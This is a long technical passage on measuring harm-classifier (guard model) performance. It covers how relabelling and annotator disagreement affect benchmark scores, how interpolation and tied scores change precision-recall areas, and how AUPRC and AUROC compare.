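Pooling determines which items are judged, but the judgements also vary from person to person. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested how much this variation matters. According to NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, the study had three independent sets of judgements for each of 48 topics. Voorhees ranked the competing systems by mean average precision under many combinations of these judgements and compared the rankings.

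The judges disagreed a lot, but the order of the systems hardly changed. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.938 means about 97% of pairs kept their order.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on a newer, heavily used collection. Its 43 topics are short search queries with no description of what the user wanted. For each topic, two retrieval academics independently rejudged a sample of the documents on the original four-point scale. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both new judges wanted distances or travel times, but one gave partial credit to any page that placed the airport near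 Paris, while the other rejected most such pages.

When the scale was reduced to relevant or irrelevant, the new judges' overlap with the original judgements was only 0.45 to 0.48. Their overlap with each other was 0.71 to 0.89, which suggests that judgements depend on the circumstances of the judging as well as on personal opinion. Most systems scored lower on the new judgements, but their order stayed fairly similar, with a tau of about 0.88 to 0.90. The largest changes in rank were among systems that use large language models or were trained on their output, and these systems often fell.

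Parry and colleagues also treated the new judges as search systems, scoring their rankings against the original judgements. The best combination of judges scored about 0.81 out of 1 on the collection's main measure, and the leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might only be matching the original assessors' opinions more closely than another careful person would. Harm benchmarks could use the same check. If a second team of labellers has a precision of 0.90 against the official labels, a guard model with a precision of 0.97 at the same recall has probably learned some of the first team's particular opinions about what counts as harmful.

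These results are reassuring about comparisons between systems, but they may not fully apply to harm classifiers. In the TREC studies, different people judged different topics, so a strict judge on one topic could offset a lenient one on another. A harm benchmark usually applies one policy throughout, so its strictness or leniency isn't offset in this way. If guard A learned from a strict policy and guard B from a lenient one, switching the benchmark's labels from strict to lenient helps B on every borderline item.

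### Borderline items and competing policies

A classifier's precision and recall can depend heavily on how the policy treats borderline prompts. For example, a test set might have 100 clearly harmful prompts, 100 borderline ones and 800 clearly benign ones, of which a classifier flags 95, 50 and 8. If the policy counts borderline prompts as harmful, precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.73. If it counts them as benign, precision is 0.62 and recall is 0.95. The classifier flags the same prompts in both cases, and neither set of labels contains a mistake. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline items, but an evaluator still has to count them as harmful or benign before drawing a curve.

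*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model from the company Astroware, tries to measure how many apparent errors come from the labels. Reviewers took 1,420 cases in which the guard's label differed from the English benchmark's and judged them against the company's own written policy, which it calls a constitution. They decided that the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the guard in 648, and left 41 open. By this standard, 77% of the prompts that the benchmarks labeled harmful and the guard labeled safe were benchmark mistakes, such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". The share was only 3% for prompts that the benchmarks labeled safe and the guard labeled harmful.

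After the corrections, the smaller guard's miss rate fell from 0.095 to 0.031 and its F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected figures conservative because failures that reviewers did not reach still count as errors. But reviewers checked only failures. If the guard flagged a harmless joke that a benchmark had labeled harmful, the result counted as a true positive and nobody reviewed it. Correcting only the labels that count against a classifier can hardly make it look worse. A reviewer who sided with the guard in a random half of the disputes would roughly halve its error rate, regardless of which labels were correct.

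The developer's reviewers might also favour a guard trained on the developer's policy, but they did not do so consistently, since they ruled against the guard in nearly all the cases where it had flagged too much. The choice of policy matters more. A request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" is harmless if a policy requires a target, and arguably harmful if it covers hostile language in general. Calling the "harmful" label a mistake assumes that the first policy is right.

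*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard for chatbot responses, separates mislabelled items from policy disagreements. In its review of 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of the model, 66.6% were at least partly genuine model errors. The remaining third were due only to the labels or the policy, a lower share than in the first report, though the two reviews covered different tasks and models.

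### Labels written by models

Labelling is expensive, so developers increasingly have language models do it. *Protect* (2025), a report on guard models for businesses, used a "teacher" model to relabel its data. The teacher's labels differed from about 21% of the originals, mostly because it labelled items as acceptable that had been marked as violations. Many of these new labels may well be right. But a classifier trained on them will also learn the teacher's mistakes, and a test set labelled by the same teacher would count those mistakes as correct.

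In this section's opening example, a classifier that copied the labellers exactly would have a measured precision and recall of 1, though its true precision would be 0.65 and its true recall 0.90. It would score higher on that test set than the perfect classifier, whose measured precision is 0.90 and measured recall 0.65. A real classifier would copy its labellers less exactly, but one built from the same family of models as the labeller, or trained on its output, could share enough of its errors to gain several points over a rival.

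GuardZoo is the largest attempt to put existing harm datasets under one policy. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, took 32,460 items from nine sources, including ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. The sources had incompatible categories, and some had only a safe or unsafe label, so they drew up 15 categories of harm and relabelled every item. Three language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labelled each item first. Where all three agreed on whether an item was safe and on its exact categories, as they did for 20,133 items (62%), that label was final. Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

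Items went to human annotators even if the models disagreed only about categories, so the 38% that went to them doesn't measure how often the models disagreed about harm. Disagreements over categories were probably common, since about 35% of the unsafe items ended up with more than one category. Mo and colleagues do not report how many of the original labels changed or how any guard scored on the old labels, so GuardZoo can't show how much of the variation between benchmarks comes from labelling.

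Unanimous agreement between three models is good evidence that a label is correct if the models' errors are independent. If each model gives the wrong safety label to 5% of items, all three would be wrong together on about one item in 8,000. If they make the same mistakes, it could be as many as one in 20, and no human would see those items. A guard from the same company as one of the labellers might then have an advantage, but there is no obvious sign of this in GuardZoo's results. Google made both Gemini 3 Flash, one of the three labellers, and the ShieldGemma guards, whose best F1 without further training was 0.76. The best score was 0.80, from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B. A guard trained directly on a labeller's verdicts would be a stronger test for such an advantage.

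GuardZoo shows that large differences between sources remain under a common policy. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.70 on the new labels, and 0.90 after Mo and colleagues trained it on part of the benchmark. On ToxicChat and OpenAI's set, which they had left out of that training, the trained guard's F1 was only 0.66, although the labels were made with the same policy and procedure. Harmful prompts are much rarer in ToxicChat, which by itself lowers F1. Accuracy also fell, from 88% to 85%.

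### Whether a large test set averages the errors out

A larger test set reduces chance variation, but it doesn't cancel out label errors, because the labellers' error rates stay the same. With a hundred times as many harmful and benign items, the labellers in the opening example would still miss 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly mark 0.5% of the benign ones as harmful. The perfect classifier's measured recall would still be 0.65 instead of 1, with a narrower confidence interval.

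Comparisons between classifiers are safer than absolute scores. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that take both images and text, calculates that swapping the labels in a random share $\varepsilon$ of its paired cases multiplies one measured performance gap by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ on average. A 10-point gap therefore shrinks to 8 points if a tenth of the pairs have swapped labels. With the errors in the opening example, a 10-point lead in precision shrinks to about 9 points, and at 1% prevalence a 10-point lead in recall shrinks to about 6.5 if the two classifiers have the same false-positive rate. The better classifier stays ahead in each case, which fits what Voorhees found.

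That calculation assumes that labeling errors are independent of the classifier's scores. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* warns that errors that depend on the score could widen a gap instead. Such errors are likely in harm data because people most often mislabel borderline items, which are also the items classifiers are least certain about.

Wrong labels are even more likely in a test set built from items that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this in image recognition. A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because its label is wrong, so keeping only the failures raises the share of wrong labels. In one standard image collection, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had an incorrect label. In the half of a deliberately hard benchmark that came from the ImageNet collection, 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers.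 These percentages may not carry over to harmful prompts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on images. A developer who collects hard negatives by keeping the "benign" prompts that every guard flags will also collect harmful prompts mislabelled as benign.

Averaging over judges helps more than averaging over items. Suppose three people independently label every item in the opening example, with the same error rates as before, and the majority label is used. The share of harmful items missed falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the share of benign items wrongly marked as harmful falls from 0.5% to less than 0.01%. The perfect classifier's measured recall at 1% prevalence then rises from 0.65 to 0.99. Majority voting would not bring this improvement if all three people misread an ambiguous policy in the same way.

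If triple labelling costs too much, a developer can have a second team relabel a random sample of the items without seeing the original labels or the classifier's scores. The sample has to include items on which the classifier and the label agreed. It also needs a large number of items labelled benign, because at an error rate of 0.5%, even 2,000 of them would contain only about ten mistakes.

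## How a list of scores is turned into a curve and an area

Two people can test the same classifier on the same items with the same labels and still report different areas under the precision-recall curve. A test produces one point for each distinct score, and the area depends on how the evaluation code draws the curve between those points. The method hardly matters if the test set is large and every item has its own score, because the points are then very close together. It matters a great deal when many items share a score, which is common with guard models.

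### Four ways to join the points

Number the points from the highest threshold to the lowest, and let $R_k$ and $P_k$ be the recall and precision at point $k$, with $R_0 = 0$. Average precision joins the points with steps:

$$\text{average precision} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Each step has the precision of its right-hand point, the one with the higher recall. When no scores tie, the area under the steps equals the average of the precision values at the ranks of the harmful items. The popular Python library scikit-learn uses this rule, according to *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025).

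Straight-line joining, also called the trapezoidal rule, replaces $P_k$ with the mean of $P_k$ and $P_{k-1}$. It therefore needs a value for precision at zero recall, where precision is undefined. Software often uses 1.

Expectation-based interpolation starts from what an operator could actually do. To get a recall between those of two thresholds, the operator can apply the stricter threshold to some items, chosen at random, and the looser one to the rest. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) derives its interpolation from random mixtures of this kind. Suppose the stricter threshold gives $\text{TP}_a$ true positives and $\text{FP}_a$ false positives, and the looser one gives $\text{TP}_b$ and $\text{FP}_b$. A mixture that adds $x$ true positives to the stricter threshold's total has an expected precision of about

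$$\frac{\text{TP}_a + x}{\text{TP}_a + x + \text{FP}_a + s\,x}, \qquad s = \frac{\text{FP}_b - \text{FP}_a}{\text{TP}_b - \text{TP}_a}$$

Here $s$ is the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. Where precision is falling, this formula gives a curve that lies below the straight line.

The fourth method, ceiling interpolation, comes from information retrieval. Queries have different numbers of relevant documents, so their curves have points at different recall levels and researchers can't average them directly. *Retrieval System Evaluation Using Recall and Precision* (Raghavan, Bollmann and Jung, 1989) describes the conventional solution, which uses 21 standard recall levels (0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1). At each level, the evaluator takes each query's highest precision at that recall or any higher one, then averages these values over the queries.

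The four methods differ most for a guard that outputs only yes or no. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 900 benign items, and the guard flags 80 of the harmful ones and 40 of the benign ones. The curve has only two points. The guard's flags give a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 80/120, or 0.67. Flagging every item gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10.

Average precision is 0.8 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.55. Using straight lines that start from a precision of 1 gives 0.8 × 0.833 + 0.2 × 0.383, or 0.74. With expectation-based interpolation, precision is 0.67 up to a recall of 0.80, because a random part of the 120 flagged items has the same expected mix of true and false positives as the whole. Beyond that, each extra true positive comes with 43 more false positives, so the recall range from 0.80 to 1 adds 0.04, for a total of 0.58.

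The table also gives the areas for the ten prompts from the opening section, which all have different scores.

| Method | Yes-or-no guard | Ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Expectation | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Straight lines from a precision of 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Ceiling, mean of 21 recall levels | 0.56 | 0.78 |

For the ten prompts, average precision is higher than the straight-line area because precision jumps up at each harmful prompt. Average precision uses the value after the jump, while the straight-line method averages the values before and after it. With thousands of distinct scores, the jumps are tiny and the two areas are nearly equal. More data would not shrink the difference for the yes-or-no guard, because ten times as many items with the same recall and false-positive rate would give the same two points.

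The straight-line figure of 0.74 relies on precision values that nobody could get from the guard. To raise recall from 0.80 to 0.90, an operator would have to flag a random half of the 880 items that the guard passed. That would flag 10 more harmful items and 430 more benign ones, for a precision of 90/560, or 0.16, whereas the straight line gives 0.38. *Inherent Limits on Topology-Based Link Prediction* (2023) explains that joining two points represents combining two yes-or-no classifiers, and that no combination of them follows a straight line on a precision-recall plot. On an ROC plot, the random mixture does follow a straight line, so the trapezoidal rule is correct there.

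Starting the line at a precision of 1 can inflate the area even more. A guard that gives every item the same score has only one point on its curve, at a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. Its average precision is 0.10, but a straight line to that point from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0 gives an area of 0.55. That equals the average precision of the guard that catches 80 of the 100 harmful items.

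Van Rijsbergen's *Evaluation* already treated a straight line between two observed points as an estimate of the best possible performance between them, and recommended the ceiling rule to avoid inflating results. Raghavan and colleagues objected that the ceiling rule was ad hoc and had no reasonable interpretation. On a single curve, though, it seems to give the best precision available to an operator who needs at least a given recall. In the ten-prompt example, an operator who wants at least half of the harmful prompts does better by taking three quarters of them, because precision is higher there. But the rule picks the highest precision after the results are known, so on a small test set it also picks up rises in precision that are due to chance.

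### Ten tools and six areas

These differences show up in ordinary research software. Ten tools that biologists and others commonly use to compute AUPRC gave six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684, for one set of predictions. The task was to identify a type of immune cell among 836,148 blood cells. The classifier marked one cluster of cells as positive and the other 28 as negative, so its output was yes or no, like the guard's in the example above. Average precision generally gave the smallest areas and straight lines the largest. Most of the same tools agreed on the area under the ROC curve.

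The tools also ranked classifiers in different orders, which makes their disagreement about the size of an area matter more. In a public challenge where 13 teams predicted a complication of pregnancy, one team came first under three of the ten tools' fourteen settings, tenth under four, and last under seven. In another challenge, with 29 classifiers for predicting which genes control which, one classifier ranked second with one tool and twenty-fifth with another. Rules that didn't join the points with straight lines mostly agreed with each other in that challenge. More than 3,000 published studies had probably used the ten tools by late 2023, and many papers report an AUPRC but not how the software joined the points.

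An evaluator can remove most of this uncertainty by naming the tool, its version and the rule it uses to join points, and by reporting a second area computed with a different rule. If the two areas are close, the choice of rule has little effect on the result.

The choice can also change the size of an improvement. Chu and colleagues reported areas of 0.654 for their baseline, Llama Guard 3, and 0.970 for their fine-tuned model, using graded scores and straight lines between points. At the default threshold, the baseline missed 58 of the 133 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14 of the 532 benign ones. If they had used only these verdicts instead of the scores, straight lines from a precision of 1 would have given the baseline an area of 0.75. The fine-tuned model's area would have stayed at 0.97, so its lead would have shrunk from 0.32 to 0.22. The baseline's area would have risen by almost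 0.1 because the straight lines assume a better ranking than the scores gave.

One of the ten tools, PerfMeas, has a different problem because it keeps tied items in the order the input file lists them and treats their scores as distinct. For the yes-or-no guard, a file that lists every harmful item before every benign one would give an average precision of 0.94, while the reverse order would give 0.38. People often build a test set by appending benign prompts to a file of harmful ones, so the order that inflates the score could plausibly occur by accident.

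### How retrieval researchers dealt with ties

Retrieval researchers studied ties long before guard models existed. Early retrieval systems scored a document by counting the search terms it matched, so only a few different scores were possible. Raghavan and colleagues showed that when scores tie, precision has several reasonable definitions even at a single recall level.

In their example, a system sorts 13 documents into two levels. The top level has one relevant and two irrelevant documents, and the lower level has three relevant and seven irrelevant. To find one relevant document, a recall of 0.25, a user reads the top level in random order. The older convention spread the irrelevant documents evenly among the relevant ones, so the user reads three documents to find one, for a precision of 1/3. But the relevant document is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the user reads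 two on average, which suggests a precision of 1/2. A third approach averages the precision for the three positions (1, 1/2 and 1/3) and gets 0.61.

The choice of definition can also change which system ranks higher. A second system puts three relevant and five irrelevant documents in its top level, and one relevant and four irrelevant documents in its lower level.

| Definition of precision at a recall of 0.25 | First system | Second system |
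|---|---|---|
| Older convention | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| One over the expected number of documents read | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| Average over all orders | 0.611 | 0.609 |

The second system scores higher under the older convention, and the first scores higher under the other two. Raghavan and colleagues preferred the definition in the middle row, which they derived as the probability that a retrieved document is relevant. They also showed that the older convention corresponds to drawing straight lines between points on the graph of recall against fallout, which is the same calculation as expectation-based interpolation. They could justify that curve if its points came from fixed numbers of retrieved documents, but they had no such justification for averaging over queries at fixed recall.

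McSherry and Najork (2008), in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, took the third approach and extended it to six measures, including average precision. Generating every order of the tied documents would take far too long, so they worked out the average directly. Suppose a tied group has $n$ items, $r$ of them relevant, and comes after $t$ items of which $R$ are relevant. Position $j$ in the list contributes

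$$\frac{r}{n} \times \frac{1}{j}\left(R + 1 + (j - t - 1)\,\frac{r-1}{n-1}\right)$$

The first factor is the chance that the item at position $j$ is relevant. The rest of the expression is the expected precision at that position if the item is relevant. For a group with only one item, the last term is zero. Adding up the contributions and dividing by the total number of relevant items gives the average precision expected from random tie-breaking. For the yes-or-no guard this is 0.585, compared with 0.575 from expectation-based interpolation. The 0.585 figure is slightly higher because average precision counts precision only at harmful items, and each harmful item raises the precision at its own position.

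McSherry and Najork tested single features of web pages, such as the number of links to a page, which often have the same value for several pages. In their experiments, reordering the tied pages changed the features' scores enough to change how several features ranked against each other. TREC's evaluations used one of the valid orders. If that order depends on something arbitrary, such as the documents' names, renaming documents can change a system's score even if the system stays the same.

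Ties have returned because neural networks now often run in low-precision arithmetic, which saves memory and time by storing each number with fewer digits. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested five retrieval models in a 16-bit format called BF16. Qwen3-Reranker, which turns two output numbers into a probability in the same way as the guard model Shieldstral, was the worst affected. On one dataset, its nDCG@10, a standard ranking measure that rewards relevant results near the top, could vary by 25.6 points out of 100 depending on the order of tied passages. Its score on a measure based only on the first relevant result could vary by 38 points.

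The order of tied passages also changed which model scored higher. When tied passages kept their order in the file, Qwen3-Reranker scored 75.0 and gte scored 74.5. Averaged over all possible orders of the ties, Qwen3-Reranker's score was 68.4 and gte's was 74.2. Every 16-bit result was higher with the file's order than with the average. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because the datasets tend to list relevant passages first.

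The ties do so much damage because BF16's spacing concentrates them among the highest-scoring items, which determine the left end of the precision-recall curve. Neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.004 apart just below 1, but much closer together near 0. If a guard's number for "yes" exceeds its number for "no" by more than about 6.2, the score rounds to exactly 1. Items with gaps of 7 and 12 therefore tie, although the model separated them clearly.

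Yang and colleagues fixed most of this by converting the two output numbers to a 32-bit format before computing the probability. This reduced the 25.6-point range to 1.1 points and added almost no computing time. Averaged over orders, Qwen3-Reranker then scored 73.4 and gte scored 74.3, which confirms that gte was ahead. An evaluator of a guard model can also rank items by the difference between the "yes" and "no" numbers instead of by the probability. The difference puts items in the same order as the probability does, but it does not saturate at 1.

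### Where a guard model's scores come from

A language model produces text, so the evaluator has to extract a score from the probabilities behind it. How the evaluator does this can change the ranking. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, rescaled the model's numbers for its two label words so that the two probabilities added up to 1. Chu and colleagues used the first word's probability without rescaling it.

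The two methods give the same score if the model gives all its probability to the two labels. They differ if it gives, for example, 0.50 to "safe", 0.10 to "unsafe" and 0.40 to other words. Chu and colleagues' method then gives a score of 1 − 0.50, or 0.50, while rescaling gives 0.10 / (0.50 + 0.10), or about 0.17. A guard trained to answer with one of two words will rarely give other words this much probability, but a general chatbot instructed to act as a guard might.

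Some guards don't give their verdict in the first word. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes models that write a line such as "Safety: Safe", and argues that the first word's probability is then useless for setting a threshold. It would measure only how likely the model is to start its answer in that format. An evaluator can usually read the probabilities at the position where the verdict appears instead. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Reasoning's Razor*. They wrote the opening of the answer themselves, up to the point where the verdict belonged, and read the probabilities of the next word.

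Whichever method the evaluator uses, the scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. On one dataset, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence but were right much less often. Liu and colleagues measured this mismatch with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. WildGuard, the best guard for prompts, had an average error of 14.4%.

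Bunched scores change a precision-recall curve only when they become equal, because the curve depends only on how the scores are ranked. This can happen through low-precision arithmetic or when results are saved to two decimal places, which turns 0.9999, 0.9990 and 0.9960 into 1.00. Even when the scores stay distinct, bunching makes a threshold hard to choose. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, found that the F1 scores of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so the usual threshold of 0.5 understated both models' performance.

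Guards that reason in writing before giving a verdict have the most extreme scores. Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by stopping a model after each word of its reasoning and reading off the probability of "unsafe". In one example, the probability for a harmless input rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the reasoning. On average, it rose in the same way across the models' false positives. By the time such a model gives its verdict, its reasoning already favors one side, and the final probability mostly reflects the text it has just written.

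Reasoning improved the accuracy of a version of Llama 3 8B trained as a guard, but it lowered recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a strict threshold, where the false-positive rate was 1%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that a guard for text and images gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one. At the same false-positive rate, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

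A tie among the top scores explains losses of this size. The yes-or-no guard in the earlier example has a false-positive rate of 40/900, or 4.4%. To lower that rate to 1%, an operator would have to keep only a random 22.5% of the guard's flags, and recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.18. If the guard's scores were better spread, the operator could drop the lowest-scoring flags first and keep far more of the harmful items.

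Running a reasoning guard several times and using the share of "unsafe" verdicts as its score would break few of these ties. When Na regenerated the reasoning, only 2.5% of the verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 doesn't solve the problem either. Chegini and colleagues tried this with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. With reasoning turned off, recall at a 1% false-positive rate averaged 30.6% using word probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence, which gave zero recall on five of the nine datasets. Yet the two kinds of score mostly ranked items alike, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Stated confidence probably did worse because the model uses only a few round numbers. If 2% of benign items share the highest stated confidence, any threshold that flags something flags at least that 2%, so recall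 at a 1% false-positive rate is zero.

Developers can also train a guard to give graded scores from the start. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes one that rates risk from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. Na's own guard computes a probability from the model's internal representation of the exchange instead of generating a written verdict. Its calibration error was 4.3%, and its scores were spread widely enough to allow the threshold to be adjusted.

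*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark, compared 19 guards by F1, recall and false-positive rate, but left out AUPRC for two reasons. Several commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, did not provide a score. For the open models, no evidence showed that word probabilities were calibrated estimates of how likely content was to be unsafe.

The lack of scores is a good reason not to report areas. In a table that mixed yes-or-no services with guards that give graded scores, the areas would depend heavily on the rule for joining points into a curve, and straight lines could favour the services that gave the least information. Calibration is a weaker reason, because a precision-recall curve uses only the order of the scores. Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, divides all of a model's output numbers by the same constant. It can improve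 calibration greatly, but for a two-label guard it doesn't change the order of the items, so the curve stays the same. Kang and colleagues could have reported areas for the open models alone. Without areas, each guard appears at a single operating point, and a badly placed default threshold can make a good guard look bad.

### One pooled list or several curves

Most harm benchmarks contain several categories or datasets. An evaluator can put all the items in one list and draw one curve, or draw a curve for each category or dataset and average the areas. The two methods can give different areas even when no scores are tied.

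Suppose a classifier scores four items about violence and four about fraud.

| Category | Harmful items | Benign items | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Fraud | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Both in one list | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.82 |

Within each category, every harmful item ranks above every benign one, so both areas are 1 and their average is 1. In the pooled list, the two benign violence items rank above the two harmful fraud items. The precisions at the four harmful items are then 1, 1, 3/5 and 4/6, which average 0.82.

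The pooled curve is the right one for a system with a single threshold. A threshold of 0.4 is low enough to catch the fraud, but it also flags both benign items about violence, so precision is 0.67. No single threshold classifies every item correctly, but an operator who can set one for each category could use 0.75 for violence and 0.35 for fraud and make no mistakes. The separate curves are the right ones for that system. The test set for a pooled curve also has to contain the categories in the same proportions as the system's real inputs, because a category with more items has more influence on the curve.

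A high area for each category but a much lower pooled area suggests that the classifier ranks well within each category but uses a different scale for each. Adding 0.4 to every fraud score in the example would raise the pooled average precision to 1 without retraining. Calibrating each category separately can therefore change the pooled curve by reordering the list, whereas applying the same correction to every item leaves the order unchanged.

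Pooling can also make a classifier look much better than it is. Suppose one dataset has 900 harmful and 100 benign items, and another has 100 harmful and 900 benign. A classifier recognises which dataset an item comes from and scores everything from the first above everything from the second, but orders the items within each dataset randomly. Its expected area is about 0.90 on the first dataset and 0.10 on the second, which is no better than chance on either. On the pooled list its area is about 0.88, while chance would give 0.50. Fomin found that a classifier can usually identify a prompt's source, so this could happen in practice. An evaluator who pools datasets should also publish the separate curves.

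Retrieval researchers faced the same choice when combining results across queries. *Evaluation* distinguishes micro-evaluation, which adds up the counts from all queries at the same system setting, from macro-evaluation, which averages the precision of each query. In its example, a system retrieves 25 documents for one query, 20 of them relevant, and 40 for another, 24 of them relevant. Micro-evaluation gives a precision of 44/65, or 0.68, and macro-evaluation gives the mean of 0.80 and 0.60, or 0.70. Macro-evaluation became the usual method in retrieval because each query stands for a user, and a user whose question has few relevant documents matters as much as any other.

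The case for equal weights is weaker for harm categories. An operator may well care as much about self-harm as about violence, even if self-harm is much rarer, and equal weights then stop the common category from hiding failures on the rare one. But an area computed from 20 harmful items is far less certain than one computed from 2,000, and a plain average weights both equally. Equal weights for datasets are harder to defend, because the number of datasets on a topic mostly depends on what researchers happened to publish.

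Weighting each dataset by its size is a common compromise. It differs from pooling because each dataset still gets its own score. Na compared guards this way on six sets of responses, using F1. Na's guard came first with 77.31, and the more efficient of two reasoning guards scored 77.14. A plain average of the same six scores reverses the order, with 80.0 for the reasoning guard and 79.7 for Na's. Na's guard does best on the two largest text sets, and the reasoning guard is ahead on the other four.

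## Whether the precision-recall area or the ROC area says more about a classifier

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can both be calculated from the same scores and labels. The usual advice is to report AUPRC when harmful items are rare. The argument is that harmful items are rare in real use, and an ROC curve can then look excellent even though most flags are wrong. On this argument, AUPRC is the better measure because it makes that failure visible, as a good measure should, and AUROC does not.

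Much of this debate goes back to Davis and Goadrich (2006), who remarked in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that ROC curves can give an overly optimistic view of a classifier when one class greatly outnumbers the other. They reasoned that when there are very many benign items, a large rise in false positives barely changes the false-positive rate.

### The strongest case for AUPRC

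In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) supported the argument by simulating scores for five kinds of classifier, from random to perfect, and testing each on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, a mediocre classifier found 500 of the positives in both sets but raised 160 false alarms on the balanced set and 1,600 on the imbalanced one. Its precision therefore fell from about 75% to about 25%, while its point on the ROC plot stayed the same.

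Saito and Rehmsmeier's other example is harder to answer. Two classifiers both have an AUROC of 0.8, but one puts many positives at the very top of its ranking, while the other mixes negatives into the top and leaves few positives near the bottom. The values in this table follow from the score distributions they used.

| | Strong at the top | Weak at the top |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
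| AUPRC, one negative per positive | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| AUPRC, ten negatives per positive | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| False-positive rate at a recall of 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.054 |
| False-positive rate at a recall of 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would want the first classifier, which has a higher AUPRC but no higher AUROC. Its AUPRC is also higher on the balanced set, so the rarity of positives can't fully explain the difference.

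### Where the argument goes wrong

Harmful items are rare in most traffic but often not in test sets. Llama Guard's own test set was 48% harmful, so an AUPRC measured on it doesn't show how well the classifier would perform when harmful items are rare. At most, the argument for AUPRC supports computing it at the prevalence of harmful items in the traffic.

An ROC curve can look good while most flags are wrong. The earlier example classifier, with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, sits close to the ideal corner of the ROC plot, yet at 0.1% prevalence about 92% of its flags are false. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that no information is lost, because anyone can calculate precision from the prevalence and a point on the curve. Many readers won't do the calculation,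 so Saito and Rehmsmeier have a fair point that the precision-recall plot is easier to read, but that doesn't show that AUPRC ranks classifiers better.

Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a given test set, one classifier's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. The two areas can therefore rank a pair of classifiers differently only when their curves cross. In their example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier has a lower AUROC than the other (0.813 against 0.875) but a far higher AUPRC (0.514 against 0.038), because it ranks over half of the positives very highly.

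Whether a measure should reveal a high share of wrong flags depends on who is using it. An operator needs to know that share at a particular threshold, which an AUPRC of 0.51 doesn't give. A developer choosing between two classifiers needs to know only which is better. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that what matters for this purpose is whether a measure rewards the right improvements, not how high its value is.

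### How the two areas weight mistakes

McDermott and colleagues express both areas as averages over the harmful items. Set the threshold at the score of harmful item $i$, and let $F_i$ be the false-positive rate there and $t_i$ the flag rate. With prevalence $\pi$,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{mean}(F_i), \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\text{mean}\!\left(\frac{F_i}{t_i}\right)$$

For the ten prompts in the opening section, the false-positive rates at the four harmful prompts are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. They average 0.21, and subtracting that from 1 gives the AUROC of 0.79. The flag rates at the same four prompts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Dividing each false-positive rate by its flag rate and averaging the results gives 0.42. Multiplying that by the benign share of 0.6 gives 0.25, and subtracting from 1 gives the average precision of 0.75.

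Apart from the fixed factor $1-\pi$, the two areas differ only because the precision-recall area divides by the flag rate. The flag rate is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there lower the precision-recall area more than those further down.

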